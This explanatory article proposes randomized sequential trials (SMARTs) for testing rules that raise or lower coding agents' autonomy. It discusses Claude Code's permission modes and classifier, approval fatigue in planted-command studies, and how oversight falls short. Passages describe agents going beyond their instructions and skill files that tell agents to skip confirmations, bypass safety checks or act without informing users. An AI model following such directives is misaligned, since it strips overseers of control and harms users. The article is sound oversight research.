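# Sequential randomized trials for testing staged autonomy in AI agents

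## Agent autonomy, human oversight and randomized trials

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running commands or editing files. An organization that uses one must decide how much the agent may do before a person reviews its work, and many organizations revise this limit as the agent's record grows. A staged autonomy rule is a written rule for raising, keeping or lowering an agent's autonomy based on that record. Organizations usually adopt such rules on judgment, without testing them against alternatives. Doctors face a similar problem when they step a treatment up or down depending on how the patient responds. Biostatisticians test rules for these treatment decisions with the sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART), which randomizes some or all participants more than once. Whether this design suits agents depends on what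 oversight involves in practice and what random assignment would add to the records companies already keep.

### What an agent does between instruction and result

Most agents work in a loop. *Agent loop*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the model in its coding agent, Claude Code, evaluates the user's instruction, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats these steps until the task is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and the user can interrupt at any point. If a developer asks for a fix to a failing test, the agent might search the codebase, open six files, edit two of them, install a missing package, run the tests, read the errors, edit again and propose the change for merging. A one-sentence request could therefore lead to perhaps thirty actions, some of which affect things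 other than the two edited files.

An agent's work can be checked at almost any stage. Before the work starts, the developer can limit the agent's tools or require approval of its plan. Before a particular action takes effect, a person can approve it or a program can screen it. A person can also watch the work and stop it midway, or read the finished code and the logs. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began oversight as early as configuration and planning and continued it through verification. Reading the finished code is the most familiar of these checks, but it can miss harmful actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code.

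An agent's oversight level is how much checking stands between its proposed action and the action's effect. Less checking means more autonomy.

### Autonomy is not capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without involving the user, and uses "capability" to mean how well it performs on evaluation benchmarks. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Developers can therefore change an agent's autonomy without changing its model, tools or environment. This matters for experiments because a team can randomly assign how closely it checks an agent, but cannot make the agent more capable that way.

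Feng and colleagues describe five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans and directs the work while the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. In the fuller text published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, an approver steps in only when the agent meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

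Graded scales of this kind are older than today's agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a short history that starts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work and includes the levels of driving automation for cars. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applies the five user roles to deployed agents and also records which actions need explicit approval.

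Most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to address this. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, a standby user helps a little more in each further round until it reaches that score, and the least help that suffices sets the agent's autonomy level. The procedure would show a team how much help an agent needs on benchmark tasks, but not how long to keep approving its actions in the team's own codebase or what sort of record should end the approvals.

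The example throughout is an invented trial. Its unit is a deployment, meaning one coding agent working for one team over a period, and it has four oversight levels. These levels roughly correspond to settings in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation of what Claude Code may do without asking.

| Level in the example trial | What happens to a proposed action | Nearest Claude Code mode | Nearest user role |
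|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent only suggests it | Plan | Operator |
| 2 | A human approves it if it is consequential | Manual | Approver |
| 3 | An automated check blocks it if it is risky, and humans audit a sample | Auto | Between approver and observer |
| 4 | The agent takes it freely within set permissions and reports afterwards | Bypass permissions | Observer |

The trial's levels are numbered differently from those of Feng and colleagues, whose level 4, the approver, is closest to level 2 here. Their levels depend on the whole division of labour, including who plans. In the trial, the agent plans and does the work itself from level 2 upward, and only the checking changes. The match with the product is also loose, since a team using auto mode would have to organize the human audit itself.

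Each deployment is randomly assigned to start at level 2 or level 3. After four weeks, it reaches a decision point, when the rule sets or changes its level. Deployments that fail a preset check move down one level, and those that pass are randomly assigned to move up one level or stay. A deployment can therefore reach level 1 only by failing at level 2, and level 4 only by passing at level 3 and then being assigned to move up. The trial measures the outcome at week 12.

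### Autonomy already moves with experience

Guidance on managing agents now recommends graduated autonomy, in which developers relax approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated reliability. Some designs also reduce autonomy automatically after a security event.

Claude Code contains a small rule of this type. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, screens actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The announcement does not compare these thresholds with others, and a limit of two or five consecutive blocks might serve users better. It also marked a much larger change, in which new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode from August 2026. Anthropic has since made auto mode the usual starting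 mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The default for many developers therefore rose from roughly level 2 to roughly level 3 without randomization.

Users also stage autonomy informally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea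 that people who approve less have stopped paying attention.

### What the usage records leave open

These figures describe how people behave, but they do not show that moving from approval to monitoring after some number of sessions produces better work or fewer accidents than moving earlier, later or never. Learning may not fully explain the figures either. Anthropic notes that the product's default at the time was manual approval, so part of the rise may be users changing a setting they never wanted, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also presumably like the product, and may have been readier to delegate from the start.

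Task difficulty also confounds comparisons in Anthropic's wider data. On its public API, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67% on the most complex. Comparing closely supervised work with loosely supervised work in those records would therefore largely mean comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but the product was also changing during those months.

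The case for auto mode is more useful here because it includes outcomes. Anthropic reports that adopters on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It also re-graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic does not describe assigning anyone to a mode at random, so the teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been faster. The harm figures are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode will show a lower share of serious harm without being any safer.

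One of the company's comparisons avoids the problem of self-selection. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, so differences in the work cannot explain the gap. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer and writer Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than constant prompting, which wears down people's attention, but wanted more independent confirmation of the security results. The experiment concerns a single planted command in an unfamiliar codebase, whereas a team deciding when its agent should leave level 2 needs to know what happens to its own code over months under different promotion rules.

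Ordinary comparisons between teams are unlikely to isolate the effect of autonomy, because the people who grant it differ in many other ways. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much autonomy they gave the agents in eleven kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work accounted for 2.1%. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but they suggest that people who give agents wide autonomy usually supervise them differently too. A raw comparison cannot separate the effect of the autonomy from the effect of the supervisor.

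### Potential outcomes, confounding and randomization

Statisticians define this effect precisely using potential outcomes. For simplicity, suppose a deployment stays at its starting level for all twelve weeks. Let Y(2) be 1 if a serious defect would reach production under level 2 and 0 if not, and let Y(3) be the same for level 3. Both describe the same team and agent over the same weeks. The effect of level 3 on this deployment, relative to level 2, is Y(3) − Y(2). Nobody can observe this difference because the deployment runs at only one of the two levels. The realistic target is the average effect across many deployments, E[Y(3)] − E[Y(2)], where E means the average.

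Confounding occurs when something affects both a deployment's autonomy level and its outcome. Suppose there are 400 deployments, half with teams experienced in supervising agents and half with new teams. Moving from level 2 to level 3 raises the defect risk from 10% to 15% for experienced teams and from 30% to 40% for new teams. Suppose also that the teams choose their own level, and that 80% of experienced teams pick level 3 while 80% of new teams pick level 2.

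| Deployments with a serious defect | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams choose: experienced | 4 of 40 | 24 of 160 |
| Teams choose: new | 48 of 160 | 16 of 40 |
| **Teams choose: all** | **52 of 200 (26%)** | **40 of 200 (20%)** |
| By lot: experienced | 10 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| By lot: new | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| **By lot: all** | **40 of 200 (20%)** | **55 of 200 (27.5%)** |

Level 3 raises risk by 7.5 percentage points on average, but it appears to lower risk by 6 points when teams choose their own level. This is because experienced teams, which have fewer defects at any level, choose level 3 more often.

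Randomization means assigning the level by a chance mechanism with known probabilities, here a fair coin. The coin flip doesn't depend on a team's experience, so each level gets about the same mix of teams. If A is the assigned level, the average outcome among deployments assigned to level 3 is E[Y(3) | A = 3]. Because A is independent of the potential outcomes, this equals E[Y(3)], the average if every deployment had run at level 3. The same holds for level 2, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect. Real coin flips would rarely split the teams as evenly as the table does, but chance imbalances tend to shrink as the trial grows, and standard errors allow for them.

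An analyst who had recorded each team's experience could have reached the right answer without random assignment, by comparing teams with the same experience. This method accounts only for differences that someone recorded and measured well. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Hearing about incidents presumably does not make people careless. The researchers suggested that heavier users both hear of more incidents and approve more, so they adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents, and for how they had recruited the developer. The odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76. Either the knowledge has a surprising effect or something else separates the two groups, and the survey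 cannot show which. Random assignment also balances groups on unrecorded differences, apart from chance.

Under staged rules, an agent's own record becomes a confounder because teams promote agents that have done well. If promoted agents go on to have fewer defects than the rest, the reason may be that they were already better, not that they were promoted. Randomizing the starting level does not separate these explanations. The example trial therefore randomizes again at week 4, among deployments that have all passed the same check.

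## Writing a staged autonomy rule precisely enough to test

A trial can compare staged autonomy rules only if different people applying the same rule to the same record would set the same oversight level. "Give the agent more freedom once it has proved reliable" is too vague, since one manager might promote an agent after a quiet week and another after fifty clean changes. Health researchers had the same problem with treatments that change as the patient responds. They call a written plan for such a treatment an adaptive intervention or a dynamic treatment regime, and build it from four parts.

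### Four parts of an adaptive rule

Decision points are the moments when the rule sets or changes the treatment. Options are the treatments it can choose between at each point. Tailoring variables are the information it uses to choose, and decision rules are the "if, then" statements that link this information to the options. *Developing adaptive interventions for adolescent substance use treatment settings* applies the scheme to where a young person should receive treatment, with a decision every three months. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the example of a stop-smoking programme with much more frequent decision points, one every two hours of the participant's waking day.

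*Statistical design and analysis in trials of proportionate interventions* describes a complete rule for children with autism who speak very little. Each child starts with two teaching sessions a week. At week 12, the sessions stay at two a week if the child's spontaneous communication has increased by at least 25%, and rise to three if it hasn't. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* explains that a decision rule includes the values of the tailoring variable that lead to each option, which here are set by the 25% threshold. If the rule used "good progress" instead of a number, two clinicians could send the same child to different treatments, and a trial would partly be comparing the clinicians.

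One of the rules in the example trial looks like this in the same form. Start the deployment at level 3. At week 4, if it failed the preset check, then move it to level 2; if it passed, then move it to level 4. The decision points are the start and week 4, and the tailoring variable is the result of the check. The check itself needs the same precision. If it counted reverted code changes, for instance, the rule would have to state how many make a failure, whether a change merged in week 3 and reverted in week 5 counts, and what happens to a deployment that merged only four changes. (Which signal the check should use is a separate problem.)

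### Auto mode as a decision rule

Claude Code's auto mode contains a rule that already runs in many sessions. Most of the agent's actions skip the classifier because file reads and edits inside the project don't need review. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages, a fast filter that errs toward blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence its decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach.

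In "if, then" form, Anthropic's current documentation of the fallback to manual approval amounts to this:

- If the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in the session, then pause auto mode and ask the user about the action.
- If the user approves that action, then resume auto mode.
- If the session is an unattended run with nobody to ask, then refuse the action and let the agent carry on.
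- Otherwise, stay in auto mode.

The decision points are the classifier's blocks and the user's answers. The options are auto mode and manual approval, and the two counts are the tailoring variables. The total count lasts for the whole session and resets only when it triggers a fallback itself. Users cannot change either threshold.

This is precise enough to show that the return to manual approval can be brief. A single approval ends it, so if users approve these requests as readily as other prompts, the stricter level will often last for only one action. The counts also reset in the next session, so a bad week does not affect the following one. A team that wanted a lasting demotion would have to add its own rule.

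Anthropic previously described terminating unattended runs at the same thresholds, but the agent now keeps working after reaching them. Trials run before and after this change could both report testing "three in a row or twenty in total" even though they tested different rules.

The documentation does not specify whether a file read, which skips the classifier, breaks a run of three blocks, or what happens if the user refuses the action. It also does not justify the thresholds of three blocks in a row and twenty in total. When Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks, and three independent mistakes in a row would almost never happen. But mistakes with a common cause do cluster. A classifier that does not recognize the company's storage service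 may block every upload to it, and Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks such context. The rule may therefore return an agent to manual approval for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

### A proposal for earned autonomy

Auto mode's rule works within a session. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule for an agent's longer development that gives each skill its own tier. At the first tier the agent only observes, and at the second it drafts work that a supervisor reviews in full. At the third, a person approves the agent's work before it has any outside effect, and at the fourth the agent acts alone under monitoring.

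The main tailoring variable is the correction rate ρ(W), the share of outputs in a window W of N consecutive outputs that a human had to correct. Leaving the observation stage requires only a human's authorization after a set number of sessions. For every later promotion, at window t, all of these conditions must hold:

- The rate has fallen compared with three windows earlier: ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_{t−3}).
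- The rate is low enough: ρ(W_t) ≤ τ_corr.
- If a validated quality scorer is available, at least a proportion p of the outputs reach an acceptable score τ.
- A human authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

Demotion is automatic when the correction rate exceeds a second threshold or when the inputs become too unlike those the agent has received before.

Writing the conditions in symbols reveals a flaw. Suppose τ_corr is 8%. An agent with correction rates of 20%, 14%, 10% and 6% in four successive windows meets the first two conditions. An agent with no corrections in any window never meets the first, because zero is not less than zero. A trial that automated the rule as printed would therefore keep its best agents at their current tier forever. Weber and Taneja presumably do not intend this, and replacing "<" with "≤" would fix it.

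| Part | Auto mode's fallback | Digital Apprentice | One rule in the example trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Each block and each answer from the user | The end of each window for promotion; continuous monitoring for demotion | Start and week 4 |
| Options | Auto mode or manual approval | Four tiers per skill | Start at level 3; later level 2 or 4 |
| Tailoring variables | Blocks in a row and in the session | Correction rate, quality scores, unfamiliarity of inputs | Pass or fail on the preset check |
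| Still unspecified | The effect of a refusal; the reason for 3 and 20 | The window length and every threshold; the grounds for authorization | The content of the check |

A research team could fill in the missing thresholds, but human authorization is harder to specify. If supervisors promote only the agents they already trust, their private judgment becomes part of the rule and brings back the confounding that randomization was meant to remove. A trial could instead allow supervisors only to veto promotions on listed safety grounds, and record each veto.

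The proposal also lacks evidence on promotion. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per arm and had a language model score the outputs. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned a professional's methods. It dropped to 0.930 when the topics shifted, and a change of technique restored it. The pilot included no promotions or demotions, so it cannot show whether earned tiers work better than fixed ones. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking.

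### Assigned and delivered oversight

Inattentive reviewers are a problem for any trial of oversight, however well written the rule. The assigned level is the one that randomization or the rule sets for a deployment, and the delivered oversight is the checking that the deployment's actions receive. The two can differ because of approval fatigue, in which people who answer many permission prompts stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this likely, because users must pursue their own goals while supervising a fast stream of actions. Their position paper draws mainly on earlier research into automation.

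The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study of auto mode, in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The research vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

The testers' 13.6% is 143 blocked commands, and the classifier's 89% is 937. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them blocked, so the remaining cells of the table can be calculated.

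| Planted commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Human testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not describe how the vendor chose when to plant each command, and the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Even early in a session, about five in six dangerous commands got through, so fatigue within the session cannot account for most of the failures.

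Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. Users may also reject a plan to improve it rather than to prevent harm. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more when deciding the direction of their work than when asked to approve one more command.

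The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well a real team would do. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer who would have to restore a deleted database might read the prompt more carefully. But a developer who has approved thousands of harmless requests from the same agent might read it less carefully, and the testers at least knew they were being evaluated. The study also comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and wanted to change its default. Anthropic does not say who wrote the dangerous commands, and if they were drawn from the categories the classifier targets, the results would overstate how well it performs. Anthropic also reported that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. None of this seems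 enough to eliminate a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap in a working team could be much smaller.

Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Incident reports cannot be used to estimate how often approval fails, because they leave out the cases where it works.

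These findings complicate the order of the levels in the example trial. Level 2 counts as less autonomy than level 3 because a person approves each consequential action. If that person approves nearly everything, level 2 could stop fewer dangerous actions than the automated check at level 3. Moving a deployment down after it failed at level 3 would then leave it less protected.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose classifying agents by the oversight they actually receive. In their tier T2, a person must approve every material action. They reclassify a T2 deployment as T3, whatever its software settings require, if the logs show that reviewers approve actions reflexively. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. This classification would suit a bank making an inventory of its agents. In a trial, however,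 regrouping deployments by how attentive their reviewers turned out to be would undo the randomization, because attentive teams differ from inattentive ones in other ways. The analyst should keep every deployment in its assigned group and record the oversight it actually received.

### Settings and skills that change the level

Even an attentive reviewer cannot assess an action that never produces a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many had also created rules that automatically approve any Python program. A deployment with such a rule can nominally stay in manual mode while the agent runs scripts that nobody reviews.

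Users can also leave the assigned mode with one choice. According to Anthropic's documentation, when auto mode is available, most prompts for shell commands in manual mode include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. A session can also end up in manual mode without anyone choosing it, because Claude Code starts the session in that mode if it should start in auto mode but the model does not support it. Switching to auto mode would bring level 2 close to level 3, and starting in manual mode would do the reverse, so both would make the two groups more alike.

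Written instructions can have similar effects. An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million distinct English skills from public code repositories. They labelled about 2,100 passages by hand and trained a detector to classify the rest. About 5.8% of the skills contained at least one directive that loosens oversight, for example by telling the agent to publish without confirmation, skip a safety check or keep going where it would otherwise stop. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of these directives applied unconditionally. Directives that tighten oversight were more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills.

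A team that picked twenty skills at random from this collection would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one with a loosening directive (1 − 0.942²⁰). Teams do not choose skills at random, but the calculation shows that such a line could easily enter a trial unnoticed.

The line's effect depends on how the team enforces the level. If the software around the model holds every deployment command until a person responds, a skill cannot remove that prompt by telling the agent not to ask. If the only safeguard is an instruction to ask first, the skill adds a competing instruction. A skill can also lead the agent to bypass a safeguard, for instance by adding an option that makes a command skip its own checks. Level 4 has a different weakness, because it relies on the agent to report its actions afterwards. In the most widely copied passages, the most common kind of loosening directive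 told the agent to act without informing the user.

Scanning tools are not yet a dependable defence. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source skill scanners, and the better one found 46% of loosening directives, but nearly three in four of its flags were mistaken. When they gave the scanner's underlying language model their own definitions, it found 61%, and 29% of its flags were mistaken. Their detector also found only 61% of loosening directives in a test set, so the 5.8% is more likely too low than too high. Sanko and Tian counted instructions, and how often agents follow them remains unknown.

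### Measuring what a deployment received

For a deployment at level 2, two quantities summarize most of this. Coverage, c, is the share of consequential actions that a person had the chance to approve. The catch rate, r, is the share of planted wrong actions that the person stopped. If dangerous actions are as likely to bypass the reviewer as other consequential actions, the chance of stopping one is c × r.

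Suppose two teams at level 2 each have 200 consequential actions in four weeks. The first team's standing rules let 120 through without review, and its reviewer stops two of ten planted errors, so the chance of stopping an error is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. The second team's reviewer sees all 200 actions and stops seven of ten planted errors, so the chance is 70%. Ten planted errors are too few to judge one reviewer, but results pooled over many deployments could show how well level 2 works in practice.

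Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors of this kind, as do Hsu and colleagues. The trial must intercept these errors before they take effect, and should plant them on the same schedule for every team at a given level. Reviewers who expect planted errors may become more careful, in which case the trial would be testing a level that includes planted errors.

Ordinary logs supply part of the rest. Anthropic's *monitoring usage* lists records that Claude Code can export, including each permission decision, each change of mode and each skill that the agent loads. One label, "config", covers automatic decisions from several sources, including standing rules and the active mode, without distinguishing them. A team would need to store its settings as well to know why an action went ahead. For each deployment, the trial should record:

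- The assigned level at the start and after week 4, with the time at which each took effect.
- The permission mode of every session, and the time and cause of each change.
- All standing approval and blocking rules, including those that users add during the trial.
- Who or what decided on each consequential action, the decision, and how long a person took over it.
- How often people edited or rejected proposed actions, and how many planted errors they stopped.
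- The version of the automated check at level 3, its blocks, failures and fallbacks, and how many of the planned human audits took place.
- Whether the agent at level 4 filed its reports, whether they matched the logs, and whether anyone read them.
- The full text of every skill and instruction file that the agent loaded, with any directive that loosens or tightens oversight marked.
- The data behind the week-4 check, the level that the rule required, the level that the team set, and the reason for any difference.

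## The sequential randomized design and how it would apply to agents

A staged rule involves at least two decisions: how much autonomy the agent starts with, and what to do once it has a track record. An ordinary randomized trial assigns each unit once, so it can test only one of these decisions at a time. A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) randomizes again at the later decision, so researchers can compare whole sequences of decisions.

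### From clinical strategies to SMARTs

Doctors treating a chronic illness usually try one treatment, wait, and then continue it, add to it or switch. Lavori and Dawson (2000), in *A design for testing clinical strategies*, proposed a trial that resembles this practice. In their design, a patient's response to one treatment influences the next through a biased coin, a random draw with unequal odds. They thought patients with chronic disease might accept this more readily than a fixed trial regimen, which many abandon.

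In *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, Murphy (2005) set out the general design under its present name and credited Lavori and Dawson with the idea. Several trials already fit this design, including large studies of drugs for schizophrenia and depression. Murphy saw these trials as a way to develop a good rule, which a separate confirmatory trial would then compare with standard care.

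A SMART adapts the treatment to the patient, but it need not be what statisticians call an adaptive trial, in which the trial itself changes midway. An adaptive trial might, for example, give new patients better odds of getting the treatment that is doing well, while a SMART can keep the same odds throughout.

### The weight-loss trial

A weight-loss trial at Northwestern University, described in *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)* (Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2017), shows the parts of the design. Each participant had an even chance of starting with a weight-loss app alone or with the app plus weekly coaching. The researchers checked progress at weeks 2, 4 and 8. People who were losing at least half a pound a week on average counted as responders and continued the same treatment.

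As soon as someone fell short, the researchers randomized that person again, to either a modest or a vigorous step-up. The modest step-up added supportive messages. The vigorous one added the same messages, along with coaching for people who had started with the app alone or meal replacements for people who had started with coaching.

Combining the two starting treatments with the two step-ups gives four embedded rules, which are complete staged rules that some participants follow by design. One of these rules is to start with the app, add coaching and messages if weight loss falls short, and otherwise continue with the app alone. The researchers were particularly interested in this rule because it reserves coaching for people who seem to need it.

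*An Adaptive Behavioral Intervention for Weight Loss Management* (Spring, Pfammatter and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 400 adults. After six months, those who started with the app alone had lost an average of 2.8 kg, and those who started with coaching had lost 4.8 kg. The researchers had agreed beforehand to accept up to 2.5 kg less weight loss from the app-only start because it was cheaper. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.1 to 2.9 kg, so they could not conclude that the app-only start was good enough. Among people who responded poorly, the vigorous step-up did no better than the modest one.

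Spring had expected that starting with the cheaper app, without coaching, would do little harm because extra help arrived so quickly, in some cases after two weeks. In Northwestern University's *Tech can't replace human coaches in obesity treatment* (2024), she said the trial had disproved this. The result does count against her expectation, but it is less clear why people who started with the app lost less weight. Many of them never received coaching, either because they were losing enough weight or because they were randomly assigned to the modest step-up. The difference may therefore reflect how much coaching each group received in total, rather than lasting harm from starting without it.

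A team that starts its agent at level 3, assuming it can always tighten oversight later, is making much the same prediction. We can't infer from a weight-loss trial whether that prediction holds for software, but the trial shows that a sensible theory about stepping up quickly can fail and that researchers can test it.

### Drug courts that adjust supervision

Drug courts are a closer parallel because they change how people are supervised. They supervise people charged with drug offences during treatment and hold regular hearings on their progress. In a talk, Murphy (2007) used an adaptive drug court to illustrate staged rules. In that court, high-risk offenders attend a hearing every two weeks, and low-risk offenders attend only as needed. Anyone who doesn't respond to standard counselling also receives intensive case management, and anyone who stops complying goes back to the court for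 a decision.

Murphy called that scheme hypothetical. A later talk, *SMART Study Designs for Developing Interventions* (Murphy, 2013), linked it to trials by the psychologist Douglas Marlowe and colleagues. Those trials were not SMARTs, because they compared a whole adaptive programme with an alternative and did not randomize offenders again at later decisions.

Marlowe's group first asked whether a court could follow such a rule. *Adaptive Interventions in Drug Court* (Marlowe, Festinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a pilot experiment in which staff carried out the rule with more than 85% fidelity. *Adaptive interventions may optimize outcomes in drug courts*, also by Marlowe, Festinger and colleagues, reports that in a pilot with 30 participants, those in the adaptive programme graduated at a higher rate and finished sooner.

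The larger trial's results were more mixed. Marlowe, Festinger and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Programming Improves Outcomes in Drug Court*, found that participants in the adaptive programme were more than twice as likely to be abstinent during the first 18 weeks, but graduation rates and the time taken to resolve cases did not differ significantly. The early advantage had faded by the later follow-ups, which extended to 18 months (Marlowe, Festinger and colleagues, *Experimental Trial of Adaptive Programming in Drug Court*, 2014), so a trial that stopped at week 18 would have given too favourable a picture.

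Marlowe and colleagues attributed the early benefit to holding people accountable when they missed appointments. That mechanism may not carry over to coding agents, which have no appointments to miss. Stricter oversight of agents would have to work mainly by helping reviewers catch errors and the team learn from them.

### The example trial, step by step

The invented trial of coding agents would run as follows:

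1. A coin flip assigns each deployment to start at level 2 or level 3.
2. The team keeps the deployment at that level for four weeks, and the researchers record the oversight it actually receives.
3. At week 4, the researchers apply the preset check and log a pass or a fail before anyone draws the next assignment.
4. Each deployment that failed moves down one level.
5. For each deployment that passed, a second coin flip decides whether it moves up one level or stays.
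6. The team keeps the new level until week 12, when the researchers measure the outcome.

The design contains four embedded rules. A short name for each can combine the starting level with what happens after a pass:

- **2-up:** start at level 2; if the deployment fails, then move it to level 1; if it passes, then move it to level 3.
- **2-stay:** start at level 2; if it fails, then move it to level 1; if it passes, then keep it at level 2.
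- **3-up:** start at level 3; if it fails, then move it to level 2; if it passes, then move it to level 4.
- **3-stay:** start at level 3; if it fails, then move it to level 2; if it passes, then keep it at level 3.

Suppose 200 deployments start at level 2 and 60% of them pass, while another 200 start at level 3 and 80% pass. The 400 deployments would then divide among six paths.

| Start | Week-4 check | Level in weeks 5–12 | Deployments | Rules this path belongs to |
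|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fail | 1 | 80 | 2-up and 2-stay |
| 2 | Pass | 3 | 60 | 2-up |
| 2 | Pass | 2 | 60 | 2-stay |
| 3 | Fail | 2 | 40 | 3-up and 3-stay |
| 3 | Pass | 4 | 80 | 3-up |
| 3 | Pass | 3 | 80 | 3-stay |

A deployment that fails at level 2 counts toward both 2-up and 2-stay, because the two rules treat it identically. Each of these rules therefore has 140 consistent deployments, made up of the same 80 that failed and a different 60 that passed. Each rule that starts at level 3 has 120. Every rule includes all the deployments that failed at its starting level but only half of those that passed, so the analysis has to weight the deployments to correct the imbalance.

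### Why only passing deployments are randomized again

The weight-loss trial randomized people again if they did badly, while the agent trial randomizes deployments again if they do well. In both cases, the second randomization belongs where the best next step is uncertain. The weight-loss researchers thought that someone who was losing weight should continue unchanged. For agents, the disputed question is whether four good weeks justify more freedom. Hardly any team would agree to give more freedom to an agent that had just failed its check.

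Murphy advises restricting the options at each stage only for ethical, scientific or practical reasons. That advice clearly rules out promoting a deployment after a fail, but it less clearly rules out leaving the deployment at its current level, because moving down from level 3 to level 2 could make things worse if the team's reviewers are as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers were.

The example trial cannot detect this, because every failing deployment moves down and none stays for comparison. A team with doubts about demotion could also randomize failing deployments to either move down or stay. Ghosh and colleagues mention a trial of the drug naltrexone that randomized responders again among maintenance options and everyone else among rescue options. For agents, this version would have eight embedded rules instead of four, and fewer deployments on each path.

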